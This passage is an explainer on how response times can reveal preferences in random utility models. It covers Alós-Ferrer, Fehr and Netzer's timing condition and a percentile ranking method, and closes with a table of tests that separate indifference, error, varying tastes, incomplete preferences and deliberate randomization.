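Most random utility models need an assumption about the noise before choice frequencies can reveal a preference. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) give an example in which someone chooses between a certain payoff of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of 20. The person's attitude to risk varies, and they take the certain payoff 60% of the time. Yet the lottery has the higher average utility, because when they prefer it, they tend to prefer it by more than they prefer the certain payoff at other times. An analyst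 who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly infer a preference for the certain payoff.

Response times can help because people usually decide faster when one option seems much better. In the published version, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, show that this can replace assumptions about the shape of the noise. Let p be the probability of choosing a over b, and let F_a(t) and F_b(t) be the shares of a choices and b choices that the person makes within t seconds. The choices reveal that a is at least as good as b if

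p × F_a(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_b(t) for every t.

The condition requires that the person has chosen a at least as often as b by any deadline the analyst picks. Suppose someone chooses a 60 times and b 40 times. The condition holds if a is also ahead among the choices made within one second, within two seconds, and so on. It fails if the fastest 20 choices all went to b. Those fast choices may reflect a strong preference for b on some occasions, which could outweigh a weak preference for a on the others.

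If the two counts are equal at every deadline, the method indicates indifference. But real counts will almost never match exactly at every deadline, so the analyst must still decide how large a difference to attribute to chance. Response times make it easier to tell which option a person prefers, but they do little to establish indifference.

If the noise is symmetric, an analyst can also use response times to rank options that the person never compared. Suppose someone chooses c over a 80% of the time and c over b 80% of the time. These frequencies alone do not show whether a or b is better. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer prove that the analyst can rank them by comparing the response times for choosing c at the percentile (1 − p)/p, where p is how often c is chosen. When p is 80%, this is the 25th percentile. If it is three seconds against a and two seconds against b, then c has the smaller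 advantage over a, so a is better than b. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) extends the approach to other hidden quantities, such as willingness to pay and happiness.

These results assume that each choice follows from a momentary difference in utility, so they do not cover people who are undecided or who randomize on purpose. Slow answers do not identify such people either, because people are slow both when they are indifferent and when they are undecided. In Duffy and Smith's experiment, people took longer to choose the coin flip than to choose the shorter line, and Nielsen and Rigotti's participants were slowest when they said they could not rank two lotteries. These findings cast further doubt on the response-time split by Dohmen and Gerasimou, who took fast choices as a sign of a fixed ordering, even one with ties.

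### Which test separates which explanations

The table gives the main predictions for someone who switches between a and b. The fees are small. The last column covers a separate menu in which one option is plainly worse.

| Explanation | Small bonus on b | Same menu several times in a row | Coin flip for a fee | Putting off the choice for a fee | Plainly worse option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Always takes b | May switch | Declines | Declines | Never takes it |
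| Thick indifference | Alternates until the bonus is noticeable | May switch | Declines if the fee is noticeable | Declines if the fee is noticeable | May take it if the difference is too small to notice |
| Error | Takes b slightly more often | Mostly repeats, with slips | Declines | Declines | Sometimes takes it |
| Varying preferences | Takes b slightly more often | Repeats, if tastes last that long | Declines | May accept, if they expect to know better later | Never takes it |
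| Incomplete preference | May still alternate | May switch | May accept | May accept | Never takes it |
| Wish to randomize | Takes b slightly more often | Switches on purpose | Accepts | Declines | Never takes it |
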